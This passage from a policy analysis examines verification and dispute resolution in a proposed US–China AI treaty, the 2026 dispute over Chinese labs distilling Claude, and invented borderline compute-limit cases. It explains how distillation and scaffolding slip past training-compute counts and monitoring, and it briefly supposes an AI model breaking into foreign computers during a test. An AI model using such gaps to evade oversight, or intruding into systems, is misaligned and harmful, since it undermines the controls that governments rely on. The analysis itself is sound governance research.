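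The larger problem is that the council can adopt proposals only by consensus, and no clause bars a member from taking part in decisions about its own case. If China accused the United States of an illegal run, the council could not find a violation unless the United States agreed. The council's two members are also the most likely opponents in a serious dispute, although MIRI describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator".

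The description fits other countries better. If Japan questioned a data centre in India, and both had joined the agreement, the United States and China could examine the case together and impose a remedy that India could not block. The council would therefore work like the Standing Consultative Commission between the two leading powers, but as a court with two judges for everyone else. The council could invite other countries to join a discussion, but they would have no vote unless it admitted them as members.

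### Challenge inspections

The same problem affects inspections of suspected sites. Once the council called for a challenge inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to grant access. Foreign officials could meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The technical body would list inspectors in advance, and both the host and the requesting state would have to accept them. No country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

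These terms are stricter than those of the chemical weapons ban, which lets a country delay access for up to five days. But the voting rule is much weaker. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the council votes to stop it, whereas an inspection under the AI draft would need every council member's agreement. China or the United States could therefore stop an inspection on its own territory by withholding consent.

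Scher and colleagues say that the council's make-up reflects who holds power over AI, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. It can do so only when its members agree. Scher and colleagues also allow for other powerful states to join, which would make the council more representative but give each new member a veto.

### Separate verification

The drafters believe that the United States and China would insist on forming their own judgement rather than relying on the council. Each would run its own verification programme, using its intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it received or produced. They think this arrangement would limit the two countries' independence the least.

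Shared records would prevent some disputes about facts. Russia and the United States had no common set of measurements when they argued over the 9M729 missile. Under the draft, American and Chinese analysts would start from the same chip registers, training reports and inspection results, so they could at least see where their estimates differed.

But the duty to share everything could also discourage reports of violations. If an American agency gave the technical body evidence of a secret Chinese project, the body would have to pass that evidence to China. It would also have to pass on a report from a Chinese engineer, which could expose the engineer. The draft separately requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but it does not reconcile this with the rule against withholding information from either government. The drafters could fix this with an explicit exception for sources.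 Without one, governments would probably keep the most valuable evidence to themselves, as happened in the missile case.

### Protective action and the incentive to wait

The draft lets a state act alone when it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. The permitted "protective actions" include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the state must first try measures such as sanctions. It must also publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

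Scher and colleagues argue that governments that understood the danger would act anyway, so clear conditions would strengthen deterrence and reduce abuse. They hope the short deadlines in the dispute clause will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting, but accept that no treaty can guarantee this.

The state considering an attack would judge its own evidence. The council would review the action, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The definitions also make an attack easier to justify, because they count any unauthorised development above the compute limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A dispute over whether an unapproved run used 9.6 × 10^23 or 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore determine whether one country may bomb another.

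A simple comparison shows how the veto affects the decision to wait. Waiting is the better choice if

chance the suspicion is wrong × chance that waiting reveals this × cost of a mistaken attack > chance the suspicion is right × cost of delay

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is running a forbidden project, and it rates the harm from a mistaken attack at 100. If waiting has a 50% chance of clearing an innocent rival, it prevents an expected harm of 0.7 × 0.5 × 100, or 35. The government should then wait unless delay would cause harm of more than about 117 if the rival is guilty (35 ÷ 0.3). If a blocked inspection reduces the chance of clearing an innocent rival to 10%, the expected harm prevented falls to 7, and the government should attack once the harm from delay would exceed about 23.

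The threat of force also gives an innocent government a strong reason to let inspectors in, because refusing would make its rival more suspicious. This is the best argument for combining a weak council with a right to act. The argument is weaker if innocent governments often have other reasons to refuse, such as protecting military secrets. The drafters try to reduce this problem by allowing less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites.

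The threat would also be much less believable between the two main parties. The drafters cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. China's leaders would know that an American president would take a far greater risk by bombing a Chinese data centre.

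### Other proposals

| Proposal | Who rules on a doubtful case | Can the accused block a surprise inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap draft of 2023 | The parties, by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose | It creates no such inspections |
| MIRI's earlier draft | A 15-member council, by majority | Not alone |
| MIRI's draft of November 2025 | The United States and China, by consensus | Yes, if it is on the council |

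The 2023 draft would also have banned systems above 10^24 FLOP, but it left most of the institutional design for later. Its members would have met at least once a year to review the limit and promised to negotiate an agency that could adjust it. Until that agency existed, governments that disagreed about a training run would have had only ordinary diplomacy to resolve the dispute. Such a treaty would be easier to sign, but no member would have to answer questions by a fixed date.

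MIRI's earlier draft went furthest towards independent judgement. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025), a talk given that August, described the proposed agency as modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and monitoring chips itself. The published text gave five council seats to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected countries. Eight votes would be enough to send inspectors into China or the United States. The agency would keep reports of legal training runs private, but if it found a violation, it would give all members enough information to judge the case themselves.

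Both MIRI drafts set the same 36-hour and five-day deadlines, so the important change is in who decides. The earlier draft's council could have reached a verdict against a superpower, as the OPCW's council did against Syria. But Syria did not open its hidden sites while Assad ruled, despite the OPCW's votes, and the United States or China would probably not open a military data centre because of a vote either. The later draft is more realistic about what the two governments would accept, but it provides no official verdict when they disagree.

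Better technical evidence would help under either voting rule. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its chips:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
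- national intelligence.

The methods that rely on people could start soon, but the technical ones need more research before they could resist a determined state. Baker and colleagues also point out that a government's refusal to cooperate could itself be a breach, and that others could presume it was hiding something worse. MIRI's November draft would benefit from such a rule. A council member could still veto an inspection, but the refusal would be a violation that other governments could cite.

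### Objections and replies

Some critics object that countries outside the agreement could build superintelligence while its members held back. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter such projects without every country joining. This is plausible while the supply of chips stays concentrated. But the dispute clause gives only members a right to an explanation, so a country outside the agreement could face an attack without any formal chance to answer the evidence.

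Others doubt that anyone could verify a research ban. Scher called verification one of the plan's weak points. He suggested interviews, intelligence gathering and auditors inside companies, and argued that there are few enough leading researchers for this to be feasible. But he warned that verification would become much harder if AI systems did most of the research, because inspectors would have to check what the models were working on. This warning is becoming more relevant as AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research.

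A council member that lost confidence in the process could also leave. The draft requires a departing state to give a year's notice and to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Few governments would comply after a bitter dispute, and the remaining members could compel them only through sanctions or force. The drafters mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but left them out of the text.

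MIRI proposes starting with smaller steps because political will is lacking. Its *Summary* would have the two governments first track their own chips and share limited information. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, notify each other of major training runs, and jointly test verification methods before agreeing on binding limits. The joint nuclear tests of 1988, which came before ratification of the 150-kiloton limit, are an encouraging precedent for this sequence.

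## 2026: the US–China dispute over distillation

MIRI's proposed first steps assume that the US and China can share information about AI even though they distrust each other. A dispute in 2026 was an early sign of how hard that is. American companies, and then the US government, accused Chinese developers of secretly training models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. China denied this and said distillation is normal in the industry. No treaty covers distillation, so the two governments were not arguing about compliance with an agreement. But they disagreed about evidence and definitions, much as parties to arms control treaties have, and they had no standing body in which to discuss them.

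### The companies' accusations

OpenAI had been complaining about distillation since early 2025. On 12 February 2026 it sent a committee of the US House of Representatives a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models to three Chinese laboratories: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the requests were about coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic said the laboratories had broken its terms of service and its regional restrictions, since it does not sell access to Claude in China.

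Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories with "high confidence" from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and had watched MiniMax's campaign as it happened. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

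The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told federal agencies in a memo that mostly China-based actors were copying American models in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the claims "utterly groundless" the next day, according to China Daily's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In June Anthropic accused Alibaba as well, telling two senators that nearly 25,000 accounts linked to the company had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

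### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large model whose weights anyone can download. Six days later Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier*, 2026). He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips and used similar ones in Thailand, probably for training.

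Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened Chinese companies with financial sanctions and placement on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts access to American technology. Moonshot said K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026).

China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the reply as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. In its one argument about the facts, the ministry suggested that Chinese companies had released their models too soon after the American ones for copying to explain their quality. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

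The argument about timing is weak if Anthropic is right that MiniMax switched to collecting a new model's answers within a day. Fine-tuning on those answers also takes much less time than training a model from scratch.

### The September advisory and Beijing's answer

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

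The advisory was more specific than the earlier accusations. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, it listed the American models each company had used, the approximate dates and the skills each wanted to copy. For example, it said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. It also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure left out the cost of the distilled data. Compute limits have the same accounting problem when a model is trained on a teacher model's outputs.

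Some details in the advisory raise questions. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. One of the 12 is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, after that period and about eight months after DeepSeek first released R1. DeepSeek updated its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, or they may have given the wrong dates. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and reuse, so distilling it would not normally need permission. These problems do not refute the main charge, but they are the kind that a Soviet commissioner would have raised in Geneva and an American one could have corrected with little embarrassment.

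China replied on 9 September. Its foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "false allegations" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). The commerce ministry gave a longer answer, which Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translated (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). The ministry said the charges had no basis in fact or law. It described distillation as a neutral method that developers use worldwide, and accused American companies of putting unfair terms in their user agreements, such as broad geographic restrictions. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but also offered "constructive and professional discussions" in an AI dialogue that Trump and Xi had already agreed to hold.

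The ministry argued both that the companies had not done what the Americans alleged and that distillation was acceptable anyway. The Soviets had similarly defended their SA-5 radar tests by denying a prohibited test and relying on an exemption. The ministry's second defence only partly answers the complaint, because Anthropic and the US agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate and objected to companies doing it covertly and without permission. American developers who distil an openly published Chinese model generally have permission. The ministry's objection to the user agreements is more relevant, because it challenges the rule that made permission necessary.

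### Who queried what, and how much it contributed

In September, Anthropic published new figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists figures for five of these laboratories. The figures cover different periods, so the last column gives a daily average.

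| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

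The Alibaba figure is hard to reconcile with the one in Anthropic's June letter. If Alibaba had held about 29 million exchanges by 5 June, it held at least 122 million in the remaining eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Either Alibaba sharply increased its use of Claude after Anthropic complained, or Anthropic later linked more accounts to the company. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the published totals do not include the underlying account records.

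In February Anthropic said it was publishing its findings "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". It published mostly totals and descriptions of its methods, with one example of a typical request. It has plausible reasons to withhold its logs, which may contain other customers' data and could show distillers how to avoid detection. The US government faced a similar choice over its secret evidence about the 9M729 missile. The September advisory made specific claims that the companies could check against their own records, but other countries could not check them. An article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), exaggerated in complaining that the advisory contained no evidence.

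Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. The Chinese companies compete with it, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for the export controls it already supported. OpenAI and the US government made similar accusations, which makes Anthropic's somewhat more credible. How much more depends on whether the government had its own intelligence or relied on what the companies told it.

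I think Chinese laboratories quite likely used Claude heavily and against its terms, given the number of accounts and the different kinds of evidence Anthropic described.

 

It is much harder to say how much the answers improved any Chinese model. Logs can show that a company collected answers, but not what it did with them. Anthropic's research found that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected. A large effect is therefore plausible, but the research did not measure it for Kimi K3 or any other Chinese model. The published figures are not enough to support the advisory's claim that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy.

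A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the collected answers and compare the results, but this would require the Chinese company's data and cooperation. Anthropic may have made an indirect test possible. In October it said that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99%. If Chinese models kept improving as quickly as before, distillation from Claude was probably less important than the accusers believed. This test is rough, because the companies could still use answers they had already collected or turn to other American models.

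### The missing rule

Even complete logs would not settle whether anyone had broken an international obligation. The American charges rest on several other kinds of rule:

- **Contracts.** Anthropic's terms of service bind its customers. They do not bind the Chinese government, which considers some of these terms unfair.
- **Intellectual property.** Bessent described large covert campaigns as theft. But companies sell their models' answers to millions of customers, so it is not obvious that an answer is a trade secret. The claim is probably stronger for the hidden reasoning that some companies deliberately withhold.
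- **Export controls.** These restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, which makes Kratsios's allegation about Moonshot's servers important. They do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

An article on the legal website Just Security bases the case for government action mainly on national security, because Chinese companies could pass copied capabilities to China's military and intelligence services. That risk gives the United States a reason to protect itself, but it does not show that China has broken a promise. By May both houses of Congress were advancing bills on distillation, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). Such a law would give American officials a clearer rule to enforce,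 but China would not have agreed to it.

The two governments would also need to agree on a definition of illicit distillation. Anthropic defines it as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. It gives no number for "industrial-scale", and in February it used the term for campaigns ranging from 150,000 exchanges to 13 million. A treaty with that wording would invite the kind of argument the United States and the Soviet Union had over "heavy" missiles.

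### The September summit and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi visited Washington (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House statements (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). The two governments also planned a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next high-level exchange due by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026).

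Bessent described the plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. The dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. The talks were still pending on 17 November, and neither government had publicly explained who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

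Such a channel could be valuable in an emergency. If an American model broke into Chinese computers during a failed test, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that it was not under deliberate attack. The channel is much less suited to the distillation dispute, in which one government complains about what the other country's companies have done over many months. A government has reason to report its own accident when silence could look like aggression, but little reason to report that its companies have been copying a rival's models.

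As announced by mid-November, the channel also lacked most of what a consultative commission needs. It had no agreed text on distillation and no public definition of a serious incident, whereas the Standing Consultative Commission could compare a radar or a silo with the text of a treaty. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must answer a formal question within ten days, but neither Washington nor Beijing had announced a duty to answer the other or a right to see evidence. Most of that evidence belongs to private companies, so Anthropic would have to release its logs, and Moonshot its training records, before officials could compare them.

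The START commission published documents recording what the parties had settled, so later officials could rely on them. An alert system does not produce such a record by itself, but the dialogue could if the two governments used it to write agreed statements.

### How far the comparison with arms control holds

The dispute most resembles arms control disputes on questions of fact. Distillation has both permitted and disputed uses, as the Krasnoyarsk radar's technology did, and the accuser holds evidence it does not want to release. Specialists from both countries could narrow the disagreement by checking dates, linking accounts to companies and agreeing how to count an exchange, without first deciding whether anyone had done wrong.

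The comparison fails because the two accusations rested on different kinds of obligation. When the United States accused the Soviet Union over Krasnoyarsk, it could cite an article of a treaty both governments had signed, but over Kimi K3 it could cite only American rules and a company's terms. The advisory alleged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but not that it had ordered them. A treaty would have to say whether a government must stop its companies from running such campaigns, and what it must do when another government reports one.

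China would probably want something in return for such a promise. The arms control treaties restrained both sides, but a ban on unauthorised distillation would currently restrain mostly Chinese companies, because the leading American models are closed and the leading Chinese ones are open. Judging by the commerce ministry's complaints, Beijing might ask, for example, for fewer geographic restrictions on American models or relief from chip controls. American companies set the geographic restrictions themselves, so Washington could not simply offer to lift them, and it would be reluctant to relax chip controls meant to preserve the American lead in AI.

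## Would an AI agreement need a commission? Three borderline cases

The United States and China have not yet agreed on any AI limit that a laboratory could break. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also discussed superintelligence, but Trump gave no specific definition of it.

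Testing whether a commission would help therefore requires invented cases. The three below apply the limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, under which training runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval, further training of a model older than the agreement may not exceed 10^23 FLOP, and no run may exceed 10^24 FLOP. The companies, complaints and test scores are fictional. The running times use the drafters' assumption that 16 H100 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days.

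### Three fine-tuning runs, or one?

An American laboratory downloads an open model that is older than the agreement. Over four months it fine-tunes the model three times, using 4 × 10^22 FLOP each time. American and Chinese inspectors approve each run separately. After the third run, a Chinese analyst adds up the compute from all three and gets 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the limit for further training, and China complains.

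The laboratory declared all three runs, so both governments agree on the amount of compute but disagree about what the rule means. The text favours the laboratory, because the limit applies to a single "post-training run" and each run was below it. China can reply that the definition of a training run includes "iterative self-play or curriculum training", which can have several stages. It can add that the drafters wanted to prevent large modifications to old models, and that three medium-sized ones can amount to a large one.

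The laboratory's saved copies of the model would show whether each run started from the previous one's result. If so, a single model has received the full 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the laboratory went back to the original each time, to make a translator, a coding assistant and a legal assistant, no model has received more than 4 × 10^22, and China's case is weak. Inspectors could probably establish this within days, because the draft gives the technical body access to the code, data and saved copies for any run above 10^22. They would still need a rule on which of these facts matters.

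The parties could settle this case in advance with one sentence in the agreement that counts each run together with the runs it started from. That sentence would need an amendment to cover a model made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned copies, because the new model would draw on all of the copies' runs even though none of those runs started from another.

### The student and its teacher

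A Chinese company runs an old model with 500 billion parameters in a declared data centre and has it write about 500 billion tokens of worked examples. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The company then uses 8 × 10^21 FLOP to train a model with 2.7 billion parameters on the examples. The United States complains after noticing that the smaller model is unusually capable.

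The result depends on what the parties count.

| What counts | Total (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 8 × 10^21 | Free, with no report |
| Also generating the examples, if the student is a new model | 5.08 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| Also generating the examples, if the student started from an older model | 5.08 × 10^23 | Forbidden |
| Also the teacher's original training, if that took 5 × 10^24 | About 5.5 × 10^24 | Forbidden |

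The text again favours the company, because it counts only the student's own training. The drafters list "data generation" among the methods used to create advanced models, but did not include it in the count. The United States could also cite a different article, which restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute limits. It would then have to show why the company chose distillation, and the company could truthfully answer that small models are cheaper to run.

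The facts are harder to establish than in the fine-tuning case. The draft allows inspectors to rerun a data centre's declared work to check that the operator described it correctly. A rerun could confirm that the teacher model generated certain tokens, but not whether a customer read them or a student model was trained on them. Inspectors would need the student's training data to find out, and the draft gives them no automatic access to that data for a run below 10^22.

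Other technical checks have the same gap. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables to hinder training, which requires far more data to pass between chips than running a model does. Generating examples only requires running a model, so slow cables would not prevent it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* examines ways to confirm that known chips are not performing a large training run, but in this case there was no such run to find.

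Baker and colleagues' approach would work better, because it tries to account for all large-scale use of AI chips. Generating the examples would take 1,000 H100s about six days, and the company would have to explain what it was using them for. Training the student would also take about six days, but on only 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a declared facility.

### A better score without training

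An American company releases free software that lets several copies of an old open model make plans together, use tools and check each other's work. The model's score on a test of hacking skill rises from 20% to 60%. China complains that the model can now do what the agreement was supposed to prevent.

The company did not change any weights, so there was no training run and no compute to count. China might still argue that the research behind the software was restricted, because the drafters' commentary differs from the treaty text on this point. The main questions are whether the improvement is real and whether it is large enough to require action.

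Independent testers could resolve the first doubt with questions that the company had not seen. They would also need to separate the effect of the software from the effect of letting the model use more tokens. Suppose they find these scores:

| | Small token budget | Large token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20% | 35% |
| Model with the software | 40% | 60% |

The software then adds 20 to 25 percentage points, and the larger budget adds 15 to 20. China's complaint is therefore partly about the software and partly about the larger budget, which any user with enough money could match.

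It is unclear whether the treaty's technical body could demand such a test. The draft lets the body require tests of models created through declared training, which does not obviously include an old model with new software around it. But the drafters expect the body to watch for new prompting methods.

No test could establish how much improvement is too much. Lower compute limits would not help either, because the software requires no training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on running models would have to be more invasive than their controls on training. The two governments would have to negotiate a new obligation, probably after people had copied the software widely.

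### What different bodies could do

| Body | Fine-tuning runs | Student and teacher | Scaffolding | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private commission | Could agree to add up future runs | Could agree what to count, if both sides share records | Could arrange joint tests | Weeks to years |
| Detailed treaty with inspections but no forum | The text decides, if its drafters foresaw the case | Inspectors might trace the data; the text decides whether the compute counts | Has no rule to enforce | Days for facts; months or years for new text |
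| Council that votes | Could find a breach over American objections | Could find a breach over Chinese objections | Could condemn the release, but without a clear rule | Months or longer |
| Independent technical ruling | Could decide whether the runs formed one project | Could calculate the total | Could measure the improvement | Days to weeks |

The times are rough guesses. The range for a commission comes from the arms control cases. The Soviet Union stopped the disputed SA-5 radar tests within weeks of the American complaint, and the START commission agreed on markings for the RS-24 about six months after its first flight. The Krasnoyarsk dispute took six years, and the one over the 9M729 missile lasted until the treaty ended.

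A council can get an answer quickly but take a long time to judge it. The OPCW's council received Sudan's reply within ten days but had published no judgement on it nine months later. The council acted on Syria three months after investigators identified the attackers, but more than three years after the attacks.

The estimate for a technical ruling is the least certain because the American-Russian treaties had no independent technical body to serve as a direct precedent. In the fine-tuning case, technical staff would already have most of the records they needed and could probably rule in a few days. The scaffolding tests might take two weeks.

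These times are long compared with the training runs. With 1,000 H100s, the laboratory would finish its third fine-tuning run in about 11 hours. Even a fast technical ruling would come too late unless the laboratory had reported its plans in advance or someone could stop the run.

### The case for a commission

The draft that Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 leaves these cases open, even though distillation and scaffolding were already common. Better wording could resolve the fine-tuning case and perhaps the one about the student, but not cases about techniques that nobody has invented yet. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. After another advance of that size, a permitted run of 10^23 FLOP could do what had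 previously taken 7.2 × 10^23, and the governments would need somewhere to discuss the consequences.

They could try to avoid this by writing ever more detailed rules. Podvig and Woolf favour detailed provisions because they give the parties something concrete to discuss, but warn that overly rigid ones make compromise harder. A commission can add detail when a real case shows it is needed.

A commission would also let a government ask a question before making an accusation. In the fine-tuning case, China could ask whether the three runs produced one model or three. If the laboratory showed that it had made three separate products, China could drop the matter without embarrassment. Without a commission, China could still ask through ordinary diplomacy, but there would be no agreed procedure or deadline for an answer. It might then make a public accusation, as the United States did over distillation,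 and that would be hard to withdraw.

A commission could help most by agreeing on rules for future cases. The United States would probably refuse to admit that its laboratory had broken the limit, but it might agree that, from a certain date, successive runs on the same model count together toward the limit. China would get most of what it wanted, and the same rule would bind Chinese laboratories.

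### The case against

Every decision by a commission would need the agreement of the government that the decision restricts. If American laboratories depended more on repeated fine-tuning than Chinese laboratories did, the United States would have a reason to keep the rule vague. Chinese laboratories would then copy the practice, and it would in effect become legal because the commission could not agree on a clearer rule.

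The two governments might also agree too easily. If both wanted to keep improving old models, they could decide to count every run separately, and the limit would lose most of its effect. The RS-24 settlement had a similar weakness, because the parties agreed on markings for a missile that evaded the purpose of a rule. Other countries that depended on the AI limit would have no say in the decision.

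Inspections could also expose commercial secrets. The draft requires supervised access to training data and logs of who has seen it, and inspectors may not take storage devices away. But an inspector can remember a valuable training method without copying a file, and the two governments support companies that compete with each other. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article about AI agents and international agreements, calls the general problem a "security-transparency tradeoff", in which the monitoring that proves compliance can reveal information that a state has good reason to protect.

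Unlike the missiles and radars in the earlier disputes, most advanced AI models belong to private companies. A commissioner could promise an answer within five days and then find that the company refused to provide its records. Each government would need a domestic law to compel companies to answer. A country can join a treaty before it can carry out all of it. The United States passed its law applying the chemical weapons ban to its own companies in 1998, the year after the ban took effect. AI companies would also want to know whether a project was legal before they paid for it.

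The most serious objection is that some breaches may be irreversible. Podvig and Woolf explain that American-Russian treaties could normally survive a significant violation and leave the other side time to respond. The Soviet Union could dismantle a radar, and the United States could build more missiles if Russia did. But if a laboratory trains a dangerous model, someone can copy its weights to other computers, and inspectors may never be able to confirm that every copy is gone.

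How much this matters depends on the safety margin in the limits, which Scher and colleagues set below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. They cite a historical rate at which better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. If the margin were tenfold, it would last about two years at that rate. At the sixfold rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a later study, it would last about 15 months. Scher and colleagues hope that restrictions on research would slow this progress.

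While the margin remained, breaches as small as those in the first two cases would probably do little harm, and the governments would have a few months to talk. Once it was gone, a commission that considered cases only after a run had finished would provide little protection.

### Alternatives to a commission

Each government could restrain its own companies without a binding agreement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* gives the example of a 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two sides negotiated when and how to announce it, but neither made its policy depend on the other's.

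This approach might suit the scaffolding case, because both governments could discourage companies from releasing software that makes old models much better at hacking, without agreeing on an exact test score. It would be less useful for the fine-tuning runs, because the total of 1.2 × 10^23 would not matter without a common limit. It is the easiest approach to start with. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

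*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a technical alternative in which states build AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. An agent asked to start a forbidden training run would refuse, so the state could keep its promise with less outside monitoring. But before the third fine-tuning run, the agent would have to decide whether to add the earlier two to it. The article suggests that agents could apply the usual international rules for interpreting treaties, or that a treaty could have special rules and its own arbitral body. The second option would bring back a forum for disputes. The article also concentrates on agents that states deploy, whereas private companies are responsible for the conduct in all three cases.

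The governments could instead have an independent agency establish the facts and decide the response themselves. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear verification works roughly this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. An AI agency could calculate the student's total or measure the effect of the scaffolding. Governments would still have to decide whether the teacher's compute should count, and the United States and China could each veto action in the Security Council. The agency would therefore work better alongside a commission than in place of one.

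### A pause while the parties decide

A pause could prevent a laboratory from finishing a disputed run while officials argued about it. The draft already lets the technical body pause a run if monitoring shows worrying abilities or behaviour. The parties could extend this power to cases where a rule is unclear. A government would name the run and the provision in doubt, and the technical staff could then pause the run for up to 14 days.

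Under these limits, a pause would be fairly cheap. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 1,000 idle chips cost $48,000 a day, or about $670,000 for two weeks. The operator could reduce the loss by using the chips for other permitted work. Under a much looser limit, a run might use 25,000 chips, and a two-week pause would cost about $17 million.

Rivals would be tempted to abuse the power. The draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, and the parties could limit pauses in the same way. Staff could reject a complaint that named no provision. A pause should also end automatically if the staff miss their deadline, because otherwise a government could stop a competitor's project indefinitely by prolonging the dispute.

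A pause would be most useful before the third fine-tuning run, since inspectors would already know about it. In the distillation case, officials would need to pause the generation of examples in the declared data centre, because the student model's later training could run on 16 unmonitored chips. A pause would do little about the scaffolding unless officials could delay the software's release. Many people would regard a delay as censorship, and it would be useless after the first download.

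### Designing the commission

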